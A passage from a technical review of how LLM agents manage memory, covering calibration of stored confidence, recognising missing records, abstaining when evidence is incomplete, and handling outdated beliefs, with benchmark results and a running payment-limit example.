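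LAMB completed 92.5% of 200 ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions. AgentEvol, a trained agent, completed 88.0%, Agent-BRACE 30.5% and BeliefMem 6.0%. BeliefMem's score is so far below its published result that the setup probably explains much of the difference. Even an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training completed 24.0% when given the full history. On ScienceWorld, LAMB scored 83.5%, and PABU, which keeps a text summary of its progress, scored 61.5%.

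The evidence for the objection that listing hypotheses crowds out details is weaker. With 50 actions allowed, removing the hypotheses lowered LAMB's ALFWorld score from 95.5% to 90.5%, while removing the shared component lowered it only to 93.5%. In another test, a program tried to identify an earlier observation among four choices after eight further actions. It succeeded 98% of the time using LAMB's shared vector, but only 25% using PABU's summary, which is chance. PABU does not list competing hypotheses, so this test shows that a summary can lose details, but not that listing hypotheses causes the loss.

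LAMB's memory also lasts only one task, and a person can't read or correct its vectors directly. A text store could avoid the repetition by saving each piece of evidence once and linking every relevant candidate to it. BeliefMem already does part of this by citing passages of dialogue.

### Whether the stored numbers can be trusted

A memory's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups statements by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its statements that are true, with more weight for larger groups. A perfect score is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 70% of all notes are true, giving every note 0.7 is calibrated but does not help an agent tell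 true notes from false ones.

Liao and colleagues describe the values BeliefMem assigns to candidate answers as scores for ranking and updating, "not calibrated probabilities", and report no calibration test. The correct candidate eventually ranked first for 87.68% of 211 LoCoMo questions, but this does not show whether candidates with a value of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

Agent-BRACE tested its labels by assigning them probabilities, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and calculating the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. The paper mistakenly describes 0.28 as better than the baseline of always guessing 0.5, which would score 0.25.

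A claim labeled "unknown" lacks evidence but may still be true. Claims with that label were true 68% of the time early in a game and 54% later, while "confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time. The language model that judged which claims were true had also supplied rewards during training, so the test was not fully independent.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its system, AMV-Guard, decides whether to check a remembered fact before acting on it. On 1,240 remembered facts from simulated phone tasks, the original confidence values had a calibration error of 0.319. The researchers reduced this to 0.082 by training a simple statistical model to estimate how likely each fact was to be wrong, using features such as its age, its source and the number of records that supported or contradicted it.

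The original values gave the system no reason to check anything, and it let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as often as if it had acted every time (66.7%). With the corrected values, it checked facts before acting, allowed every safe action and blocked every harmful one. The researchers had deliberately changed many of the remembered facts, and the training data contained similar changes, so a real memory store would probably be harder to correct.

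Calibration matters because the right decision depends on both how likely an error is and how bad it would be. Suppose the booking agent's notes imply a 20% chance that running both workers at full speed is unsafe, and the agent can't check. Full speed is the better choice if failed payments would be less than five times as bad as slowing down. If the true chance is 40%, the threshold is only two and a half times, so an agent that trusted the 20% figure would run at full speed in some cases where it should slow down.

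## Can an agent tell what its memory does not contain?

An agent can weigh only the answers that its search brings up. In July, for example, the booking agent may want to know whether any other program sends requests through the company's payment account. Since March, its belief that two workers are safe has rested on the assumption that none does. It searches its memory store and gets back several notes about the provider and the workers, none of which mentions another program. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

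| Explanation | What the store contains | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stored the fact | Nothing on the subject | Ask a colleague or check the account |
| The search missed it | A note that the finance team's nightly report uses the payment account | Search again in other words |
| There is no other program | A complete, current list of the account's programs, with only the two workers on it | Answer "no" |

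It can be hard for an agent to notice that a search has missed a record. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a user had said that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write from a distant resort. The search returned a vaguer note, that she writes "only during certain visits", and the model answered "maybe". The store contained enough to answer "no", but the returned note looked relevant, so the model had no sign that a better one existed.

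### When a missing record means "no"

Database designers usually interpret missing records by one of two rules. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the database is false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) writes this as ⟨*s*, *p*, *o*⟩ ∉ *K* ⇒ ⟨*s*, *p*, *o*⟩ ∉ *K*ⁱ, where *K* is the actual knowledge base, *K*ⁱ is an ideal one containing every true statement, and the triple is a subject, a property and a value. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) points out that a knowledge base with 500 Bob Dylan songs must then answer "maybe" when asked whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless it has other evidence that settles the question.

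Either rule can mislead an agent that applies it to everything. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes a table of foods and their allergens. A closed-world search for gluten-free foods returns soy sauce, because nobody has recorded that it may contain gluten. An open-world search avoids this mistake but can't confirm that peanuts are gluten-free until someone records that they are. A partial-closed-world assumption treats some parts of a store as complete and the rest as possibly incomplete. The booking agent could treat the provider's list of active keys as complete, but not its own scattered notes on what colleagues' programs do.

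Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models can tell these cases apart. They call a "no" a certified negative if the evidence is complete for its scope *S*(*E*) and that scope contains the question's scope *S*(*q*), so that *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*). Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If a complete index of the conference has no such title, the answer is "no". If the only evidence is that the phrase is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track, the answer is "unknown".

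The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in their description of what the evidence covered. The table shows how often each model answered "no" when it should have said "unknown", and the reverse.

| Model | Wrong "no", plain prompt | Needless "unknown", plain prompt | Wrong "no", with rules and reasoning | Needless "unknown", with rules and reasoning |
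|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Stating the rules and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped overall, but some other prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Qwen had the rules and then checked its own answer, its wrong "no" rate fell to 8.8% but its needless "unknown" rate rose to 42.3%. The models had the most trouble when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. Across the four main prompts, no model recognised more than 28% of these cases. A memory search that returns the *k* closest records produces this kind of evidence. The three models are small, so larger ones may do better.

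An agent could make the judgment easier by storing each list with its scope and date, such as "all keys on the payment account, 3 March". By July, that list would no longer be enough to answer "no", because someone could have added a program since.

An auditor can also check whether an agent looked in the right places. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) asks agents questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. A correct "no" earns 30% of the score, and the other 70% depends on how the agent searched. This check works only if someone has specified in advance where such a report would be.

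### Making a failed search visible

Search tools normally return their closest matches, even when those are poor. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested the effect of reporting a miss instead. It used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and hid those that answered its 557 test questions. With ordinary results, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4% of the questions on average. When the tool replied that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the answer, they declined to answer 83.7%. A low-confidence warning above the usual passages raised the rate only to 29.2%.

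Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message and answered from what they had learned in training. They abstained on 3.2% of the questions and answered 39% correctly without any supporting passage. Answering from training is less useful with a private memory store, since a model can't learn in training which programs use one company's payment account.

The tool's messages were always right because the researchers knew which passages they had hidden. A real tool has to detect the miss itself. A simple detector, set to interrupt no more than about 5% of answerable questions, reported a miss on 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages reported a miss on 61% and 71% of them, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the questions the index could answer.

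Some failures are easier to identify. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labelling each required piece of evidence as "resolved", "empty match", "lookup error" or "stale". If the booking agent requests the account's list of programs and the request times out, it should record a lookup error, not "no other programs". The agent can treat an empty match as "no" only if the source covers the whole question.

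### Judging the store from a summary

Before searching, an agent could read a summary of its store. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested how much a reader can learn from one. The summary gives the number of active, superseded, retracted and expired records. It also lists attribute names, such as "hiking_preference", but not their values. The reader's main task is to judge whether the store contains a relevant record that would make the answer wrong, such as a plan the user later cancelled. A secondary task is to judge whether the store covers the question.

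Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of a store, which gave 444 items. For the question "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?", one version contains a valid plan, another contains a cancelled plan, and the third contains no plan. The question is the same each time, so the reader can't tell from the wording which version it has. The score is the chance that a reader rates a store with a record it must not use higher than a store without one, and guessing scores 0.5.

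A simple name lookup, which needs no generative model, served as a comparison. It measures the similarity between the question and each name on the list of superseded attributes, then takes the highest value. On the 88 questions about superseded values, it scored 0.92. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.93 to 0.94, which was not reliably better.

Across all 148 questions, these three models scored 0.84 to 0.85 and the lookup scored 0.77. The models scored higher because they did better on retracted and expired records, which the summary included only as counts. For example, cancelling the Carnival trip changes the number of retractions from zero to one, but the lookup does not use that number. When the summary also named the retracted and expired attributes, the lookup rose to 0.88 and Opus 5 to 0.91. Adding the names therefore improved the lookup's score more than replacing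 it with any of the three models would have.

The lists in these tests were short, averaging 2.6 names. When Mullick and Tüzün lengthened the list of superseded names to 60, the lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Scores for Opus 5 and two smaller models also fell, but those for Luna and Sol dropped by only 0.06 to 0.07. List length could explain some of Luna and Sol's lead over the lookup, because the version with a superseded record had slightly more names. With the length and the counts held equal, Sol still scored 0.09 higher than the lookup.

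All of these summaries were accurate, because the researchers knew the true state of every record. Real memory systems supplied worse ones. On a separate set of 661 questions, replacing the correct summary with one based on the labels of a system called FR-Bank lowered the scores of all three readers tested:

| Reader | Correct summary | FR-Bank's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
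| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Name lookup | 0.75 | 0.59 |

FR-Bank had marked 5,968 of its 18,936 records as stale, when only about 102 should have been. When a change superseded a statement, FR-Bank had left the old statement active 72% of the time. The version of Mem0 in the study overwrote old values, and the only history its ordinary search showed was when a record had last changed.

These scores measure how well an agent judges its store. Mullick and Tüzün did not establish whether better judgment leads to better answers, and all their stores belonged to invented users. They did find that attribute names can improve retrieval. Ordinary searches, each for five records, found 54 of 104 records that an agent must not use. Also fetching inactive records whose attribute name matched the question raised this to 85, whether a model or the simple lookup decided when to fetch them. The agent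 would still have to notice the records' labels and act on them.

In the payment example, if a summary listed the request limit as superseded, the agent would know to look for a newer figure. But the summary could list the limit that way only if the June notice had reached the store.

### Tracking gaps during a search

An agent can keep track of what it still needs during a search. *Knowing What is Missing* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MemR³, a system that keeps one list of the evidence found and another of the gaps remaining. These lists exist only while the agent answers one question, unlike the lasting records of open questions described earlier.

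To work out how many months passed between the adoptions of two dogs, for example, the agent needs both dates. If the first search finds one date, that date becomes evidence and the other remains a gap. A language model then chooses whether to search for the gap, reason about the evidence or answer. The agent skips passages it has already retrieved, and after updating its lists of evidence and gaps, it removes the retrieved text from its prompt. It must answer after five rounds even if gaps remain.

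Du and colleagues prove three properties for an ideal version. Let *R*(*q*) be all the facts needed to answer question *q*. After each search, the evidence *E* and the gaps *G* change as follows:

- *Eₖ* = *Eₖ*₋₁ ∪ {*r* ∈ *R*(*q*) | a newly retrieved passage supports *r*}
- *Gₖ* = *R*(*q*) \ *Eₖ*

The evidence therefore never shrinks, every supported fact enters the list, and the gaps disappear if the searches eventually find support for everything in *R*(*q*). The proof assumes that *R*(*q*) is fixed and that the system reads every passage correctly, but in practice a language model determines what is needed and what each passage supports. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a search will find what is in the store, so a remaining gap may be a fact that nobody stored or one that the search missed. And because the ideal version never withdraws evidence, it could accept the March limit as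 current and leave the gap closed even after a later passage gives 60.

On LongMemEval-S with GPT-4o-mini, MemR³ answered 71.7% of questions correctly, compared with 56.6% for a single search, 58.5% for reading the full history, and 63.4% for repeatedly rewriting the search query without keeping the lists. This suggests that the lists help, though MemR³ also differs in removing old text. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reading the full history scored higher than MemR³ (88.8% against 85.8%), but MemR³ used about 6,400 input tokens per question instead of 110,000.

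The researchers also checked 152 LoCoMo questions by hand to see where evidence was lost:

| What happened to the essential evidence | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed it | 23 | 0% |
| The search found it, but the model left it out of its list | 24 | 4.2% |
| The model kept it | 105 | 90.5% |

So the model lost evidence while taking notes about as often as the search missed it. MemR³ removes the original text and cannot restore it, so such an omission can persist. The model can also search for more than it needs. In one case, it correctly found that someone had painted a sunrise in 2022, but kept looking for the exact date until it ran out of rounds.

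These tests provide less evidence on whether a gap list helps an agent admit ignorance. MemR³'s instructions tell the model not to mention missing information in its draft answer. The LoCoMo tests also left out the benchmark's adversarial questions, which have no answer in the dialogue.

### Memories that do not resemble the question

A gap list helps only if the agent detects that something is missing. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the request nor the allergy note mentions almonds, so a search based on similarity has little to connect them. The language model has learned what macarons contain, but it receives only the memories that the search selects.

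The InMind benchmark has 125 such cases and separates three possible causes of failure. A direct question, such as what the user is allergic to, tests whether the system stored the fact. Placing the fact in the context window tests whether the model can make the connection. InMind also checks whether the fact was in the text the model received.

With the fact in its context window, GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the indirect requests correctly. Six memory systems recalled the facts in 76% to 100% of cases when asked directly, but handled at most 14.4% of the indirect requests correctly. A basic search handled 16.0% correctly but retrieved the fact in only 6.4% of cases, so some of its successes must have come without the memory, perhaps through general warnings about allergens.

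These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate cases in which the memory resembled the request. They also didn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an agent that warned about everything could score well.

Neither more search steps nor larger embeddings solved the problem. The A-RAG system could take up to fifteen steps but scored only 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on its embedding model. All six systems found the needed fact more often when their embeddings had eight times as many dimensions, but none found it in more than 12% of cases.

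Li and colleagues explain why with the example of a cat owner who asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, but a search for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" doesn't resemble a note about a cat. A search for "does the user keep a cat?" would work, but only if the agent remembers the danger to cats and thinks to check. It might also have to check for children, birds or allergic housemates. An empty result rules out only the danger the agent searched for.

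Better guesses about what to search for can still help. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes Prospection-Guided Retrieval, which expands a goal into likely next steps and searches for each one. It finds many more relevant memories but needs extra computation for every request. *Madeleine* (2026) instead trains the retriever to recognise associations. When the association involved a goal or value, ordinary retrievers left the right memory out of their top ten results 33% to 43% of the time. Madeleine reduced this to 19.7% for goals and 24.0% for values.

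Another approach avoids the search by keeping important memories permanently in the context window. Li and colleagues tested a file of up to 200 lines that a model rewrote after every session, and it raised the score to 68.8%. Such a file can't hold everything, so the system has to predict which facts will matter. MemoryOS, one of the six systems Li and colleagues tested, also keeps a user profile in the context window, but the needed fact reached the model in at most 7.2% of cases. The booking agent's file should probably include the provider's request limit. A request to start selling tickets for a popular concert at noon on Friday would not mention the limit, but the rush of payments could exceed it.

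### Learning when to abstain

When the answer remains unknown because an agent's sources conflict, the agent should report the disagreement and not take the disputed action, according to *AgentAbstain* (2026). If a necessary tool fails, the agent can still give a partial result if it labels what it couldn't verify. The booking agent could therefore report the new limit of 60 and say that it doesn't know whether other programs share the account.

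*MemTrace* (2026) found that memory systems can look safe when evidence is missing because they often abstain, but that when a question has a false premise, they need to correct it. For example, if a colleague asks how to divide the limit of 100 between three workers when the limit is now 60, the agent should tell them the current limit.

Agents can learn from experience, to some extent, to tell what their memory does not contain. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two models memories from 200 earlier questions and tested them on 400 new ones, half of them unanswerable. Declining or asking for clarification counted as an acceptable response to an unanswerable question. The table gives results on the KUQ dataset for two kinds of memory and for a fixed instruction written by people.

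| Guidance | DeepSeek-V3.2: acceptable on unanswerable | DeepSeek-V3.2: correct on answerable | Qwen3-235B: acceptable on unanswerable | Qwen3-235B: correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Condensed account of an earlier attempt | 33.0% | 51.8% | 23.8% | 48.2% |
| Reusable procedure from a successful attempt | 60.8% | 50.2% | 30.8% | 50.2% |
| Fixed instruction | 60.7% | 44.7% | 60.8% | 46.0% |

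Reusable procedures, which Tan and colleagues call workflows, helped most among the five kinds of memory they tested on KUQ. With DeepSeek, workflows worked as well as the fixed instruction on unanswerable questions and reduced accuracy less on answerable ones. With Qwen, the instruction prevented far more unsupported answers than workflows did. Combining the instruction with memory could make an agent too cautious. When DeepSeek had both the instruction and memories from a method called Expel, it responded acceptably to 87.5% of unanswerable questions but answered only 38.0% of answerable ones correctly.

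Condensed accounts of past attempts worked better when they came only from successes, while one-sentence principles worked better when they came only from failures. Memories were also less reliable on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. With DeepSeek, four existing memory methods trained on KUQ all lowered the combined score on UAQFact, a dataset built from a knowledge graph. Memories trained on UAQFact raised the score on KUQ with DeepSeek, but lowered it for all four methods with Qwen. An agent that has learned when to decline one kind of question may therefore need new examples before it can judge another kind.

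## Why do agents go on using beliefs that are out of date?

An agent that has learned to abstain can still make mistakes when its memory contains an outdated answer. Suppose the booking agent did receive the notice of the new request limit in June, so its memory holds both the old limit of 100 and the new limit of 60. In July the agent may still run the workers too fast, either because its search retrieves only the March note or because the model reads both notes and follows the wrong one. Avoiding this mistake is even harder if the agent received no notice and has to infer the change from other evidence.

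### Why a search returns the old record

A question such as "what is the provider's limit now?" doesn't include the figure, so it matches the old and new notes about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this effect on 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated value first for 53.0% of questions and the current value first for 46.4%.

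Search can even rank the old record above newer ones, because people tend to give a full name once and shorten it afterwards. In the test, the questions and the oldest statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms wherever possible, the search ranked an outdated value first 86.8% of the time.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) estimates what this costs. Memory systems passed 75.8% of its tests when the search returned no harmful outdated record, but only 6.0% when it did. If *π* is the share of searches that return such a record, the expected pass rate is:

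*P*(pass) = (1 − *π*) × 0.758 + *π* × 0.060

Cutting *π* from Mem0's 27% to 8% should therefore raise the pass rate by about 13 points, and the measured difference between the two systems was 12 points. Questions that attract outdated records may also be harder to answer, which would explain some of that difference.

### Changes that nobody announces

A conflict is explicit when a message states the change, as in "the limit is no longer 100", and implicit when a new message rules out an old belief without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for an implicit conflict. First, the new message *m*, taken with general knowledge *W*, implies that the old value *v* is wrong (*W* ∪ {*m*} ⊨ ¬*v*). Second, no message since the one that gave *v* has explicitly cancelled or corrected it.

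Such conflicts are common because people mention what matters to them at the time. A user who has broken a leg asks how to recover, and has no reason to add that last spring's cycling plans are off. Chao and colleagues distinguish two types:

| Type | Example from STALE | Example from the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: the same attribute changes | A user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland | The provider's newsletter includes sample code that waits one second between requests |
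| Type II: a change in one attribute undermines another | A user who cycles to work breaks a leg | A colleague mentions that the company has moved to the provider's cheapest plan |

The sample code implies a limit of about 60 a minute. The colleague's message doesn't include a figure, but it is a good reason to stop relying on 100.

### The STALE benchmark

STALE contains 400 invented scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote them and people reviewed them. Each scenario places the old and the new message in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, in which everything else is unrelated. Three questions per scenario make 1,200 in total. In one example, a user who loves cycling ten miles to the office later complains about having to keep a leg cast on for six more weeks. The three probes are:

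- State Resolution, which asks directly about the old belief: does the user still commute by bike?
- Premise Resistance, which takes the old belief for granted: since the user enjoys the daily ride, which scenic route could they try tomorrow?
- Implicit Policy Adaptation, which asks for help that depends on the change: what is the best way for me to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow?

Chao and colleagues tested nine language models, which read the history directly, and five memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini. They later added results for Claude Opus 4.6 on *STALE*'s code page. A language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and its errors were mostly too strict. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a selection of systems. The last row is CUPMem, a memory system they designed for this problem.

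| System | Direct question, Type I | Direct question, Type II | False premise, Type I | False premise, Type II | Everyday task, Type I | Everyday task, Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
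| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no added memory | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Apart from CUPMem, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, at 55.2%. Nearly every system did worse on Type II changes than on Type I. False premises caused the most trouble. Gemini almost always recognised a Type I change when asked about it, but usually went along with a request that assumed the change had not happened. A model may carry out such a request without checking its premise. Adding a memory system rarely helped. Of the five existing memory systems, only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o-mini working from the history alone, while Mem0 scored 8.3% and Zep 6.0%.

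These models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones. *TRACE* (2026), a system that manages the validity of memories shared by several agents, reports later results with a Gemini model. TRACE scored 91.2% and 90.1% on two groups of 64 Type II scenarios, while a static baseline scored 78.1% and 70.3%. Even the baseline scored far above the 46.0% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on Type II in the original test, so much of the improvement probably comes from the model or the test setup rather than from TRACE's rules.

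### Retrieved but not used

The plain language models in STALE were given both messages, so their errors cannot be failures of retrieval. For LightMem, which has to search its store, Chao and colleagues separated failures to retrieve the new evidence from failures to use it. The new evidence was among the 20 retrieved records for 77.5% of the direct questions, but LightMem still answered 56.1% of those questions wrongly. So LightMem did not retrieve the evidence for 22.5% of all direct questions, and it retrieved the evidence but answered wrongly for about 43%. On questions with false premises, it failed 99.0% of the time even when it had retrieved the new evidence.

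Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new message. It compared the new record with three older ones, which included the newly outdated record in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those outdated records as needing an update.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one outdated record can harm a model's answers. The experiment gave a model numbered statements and told it that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, which is the answer the test counts as correct. For each of 74 such questions, the model saw four statements. In one version, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, they were the newest statement, the outdated one and two unrelated ones.

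Adding the old statement reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 of Qwen3-14B's errors gave the old value. Qwen2.5's score on a set of 100 questions also fell, from 45% to 32%, when the search returned 512 tokens of evidence instead of 64, although the newest statement was present every time.

The old answers in this test often agree with what a model learned in training, while the updates contradict it, such as the false claim that Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have followed familiar knowledge as much as an old record, and a private fact such as a request limit might cause fewer errors. Murshed studied real changes and found a similar problem. Two of the search methods returned the same statement first for each of the 468 questions, and that statement was current for 98.9% of them, but one method also returned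 old versions below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. When Murshed showed the year of each statement, it scored 98.3% with both methods. Showing dates is therefore a simple and effective fix, as long as the dates are right.

### Larger models and newer-looking notes

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether larger models are better at ignoring stale notes, using 300 short scenarios and four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In half of the scenarios, the model had only a stored note to go on, and it followed an outdated note 92% to 100% of the time. This is little evidence of poor judgment, since the prompt contained nothing more current to follow.

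The other half also included the correct value from an authoritative source. For example, an old note lists a meeting in Room A, but the calendar lists it in Room B. The second and third columns below show how often each model followed the old note. The last three columns show accuracy in a separate comparison of ways to present the conflict.

| Model size | Followed a plain old note | Followed it when it looked newest | Accuracy, both values unmarked | Accuracy, with sources and dates | Accuracy, old value removed |
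|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Larger models ignored an outdated note in its plain form but were the most easily misled when it was dated later than the calendar entry, even by one day. Averaged over other changes to the note, a later date made the two larger models follow it 52 and 56 percentage points more often, and the two smaller ones 26 and 15 points more often. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also much more sensitive to the date than one with 1 billion.

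The larger models read the dates more accurately, but they gave them more weight than the fact that the calendar was the better source. Preferring the later of two entries is often sensible. Even the largest model tested is small by current standards, so the trend might not continue in larger ones. The failure also occurs outside memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong value as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often, with increases ranging from slight to large.

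### Expiry dates and fading

The simplest remedy is to give each record an end date. When Chao and colleagues chose dates for their test questions, they had a model estimate how long each new fact would continue to matter. "Six more weeks" in a cast gives an exact date, an urgent deadline requires a guess, and a move to another city gets a date far in the future. An agent could set expiry dates the same way, but the payment limit would get a distant date, like the move, because nothing known in March suggests that it will end in June. An expiry date works better here as a reminder to check the limit than as an instruction to delete it.

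Whether a fact still holds sometimes depends more on a condition than on a date. Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Memory*, argue that current systems preserve what an agent knows without stating the conditions under which it stays valid. If the note read "100 a minute, on the standard plan", the agent could more easily question it after the colleague's message about the cheapest plan.

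Other systems weaken old records gradually. When a newer memory contradicts an older one, *FadeMem* (2026) multiplies the older one's strength by exp(−*ρ* × *d*), where *ρ* sets how severe the rule is and *d* is the age difference between the two memories as a fraction of a fixed period, capped at 1. A correction that arrives months later therefore weakens the old note considerably, but if the agent misreads the limit and a colleague corrects it the same afternoon, the wrong figure stays almost as strong as before.

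### Preferring the newest value

A fixed rule can settle the conflict when the agent answers. Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested this in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, using the same kind of numbered statements as Poikarayil and colleagues. With a history of 262,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of questions correctly when it answered directly from ten retrieved statements. It answered 82% correctly when it listed every statement that matched the question and ordinary code then picked the one with the highest number.

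Most of the gain came from separating the search for candidates from the choice between them, and the code itself added little. When the model chose from the same kind of list, it also scored 82%, and across four history lengths the code averaged only two points higher. On 45 questions about changed facts in ordinary conversations, the method gave no measurable benefit, with 26 correct answers compared with 29 for the direct approach.

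"Newest" can also mean either the record that arrived last or the record with the latest date. Murshed tested what happens when an old report arrives late. When this affected half the facts, a store that let each arrival overwrite the last returned the current value first only 48.6% of the time, down from 97.2%. A store that overwrote only when the incoming statement had a later date stayed at 97.2%, but it fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates instead.

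Even with correct dates, an agent can return to an outdated belief if the newer source is less reliable. Suppose the provider's notice of 10 June gives the limit as 60, and on 20 June a colleague who missed the notice emails that the limit is 100. A rule that prefers the newest value would restore the old limit of 100. *LatticeMind* (2026) avoids this by comparing the strength of the evidence first. It uses the date only to break ties, and asks a language model only if a tie remains.

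Sometimes the evidence favours neither value. In 140 tests, *MoM* (2026) gave its memory two reports of where an object was, with nothing to show which was newer or more reliable, and later supplied a check that showed which was right. A store that kept only the last report was right only by chance. MoM recorded both reports and flagged the disagreement every time. After the check, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept all the raw reports. Olsson and Westlund's theory suggests the same rule for the payment case, where {60, 100} stays on the agenda until the provider replies.

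*MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes conflicts that are true updates from plain contradictions and from values that hold under different conditions. If the provider allows 100 payments a minute but only 60 refunds, both limits hold, so the newer figure should not replace the older one.

### Revising old records when news arrives

CUPMem has a language model judge old records at the moment a new message comes in:

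1. The model extracts statements about the user's current situation and files them under ten fixed areas of life, such as health or transport.
2. It looks for older records that the news could affect. It searches the same area, other areas that common sense connects to it, and a limited number of records elsewhere. A leg injury, for example, leads it to check the user's transport habits.
3. For each of these records, it decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
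4. When a question comes, the system answers from active records and treats stale ones as history. If the question assumes a stale value, the system rejects the assumption.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on direct questions and questions with false premises. On everyday tasks, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, without it. Processing one scenario with CUPMem cost about $0.37, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. The ten areas suit a personal assistant, and a booking service would need its own. Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the system, although they fixed the areas before running the test.

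The "unknown" mark is especially useful for the message about the cheapest plan. The agent has no new figure to replace 100, but it can stop relying on the old one and record the value as an open question. Passing a change on to dependent records is harder for existing systems, which averaged 2.9% on that task in the *MEME* benchmark.

A model that decides which stored facts are outdated whenever it saves a new one can delete the wrong facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, ERASE returned the current value first for 95.3% of 150 facts. With Qwen2.5-14B, it also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned, and for 13.3% of the facts the search results no longer contained any version. Marking records as invalid is safer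 than deleting them, but only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded statements, but its default search did not use the marks. Using them raised the share of current values ranked first from 34.7% to 83.3%.

### Checking again before acting

None of these methods helps if the store never received any sign of the change. The agent then has to check the current state directly, for example by opening the provider's account page before a busy evening. The AMV-Guard system described earlier decides when such a check is worthwhile, but the check can give the wrong answer.

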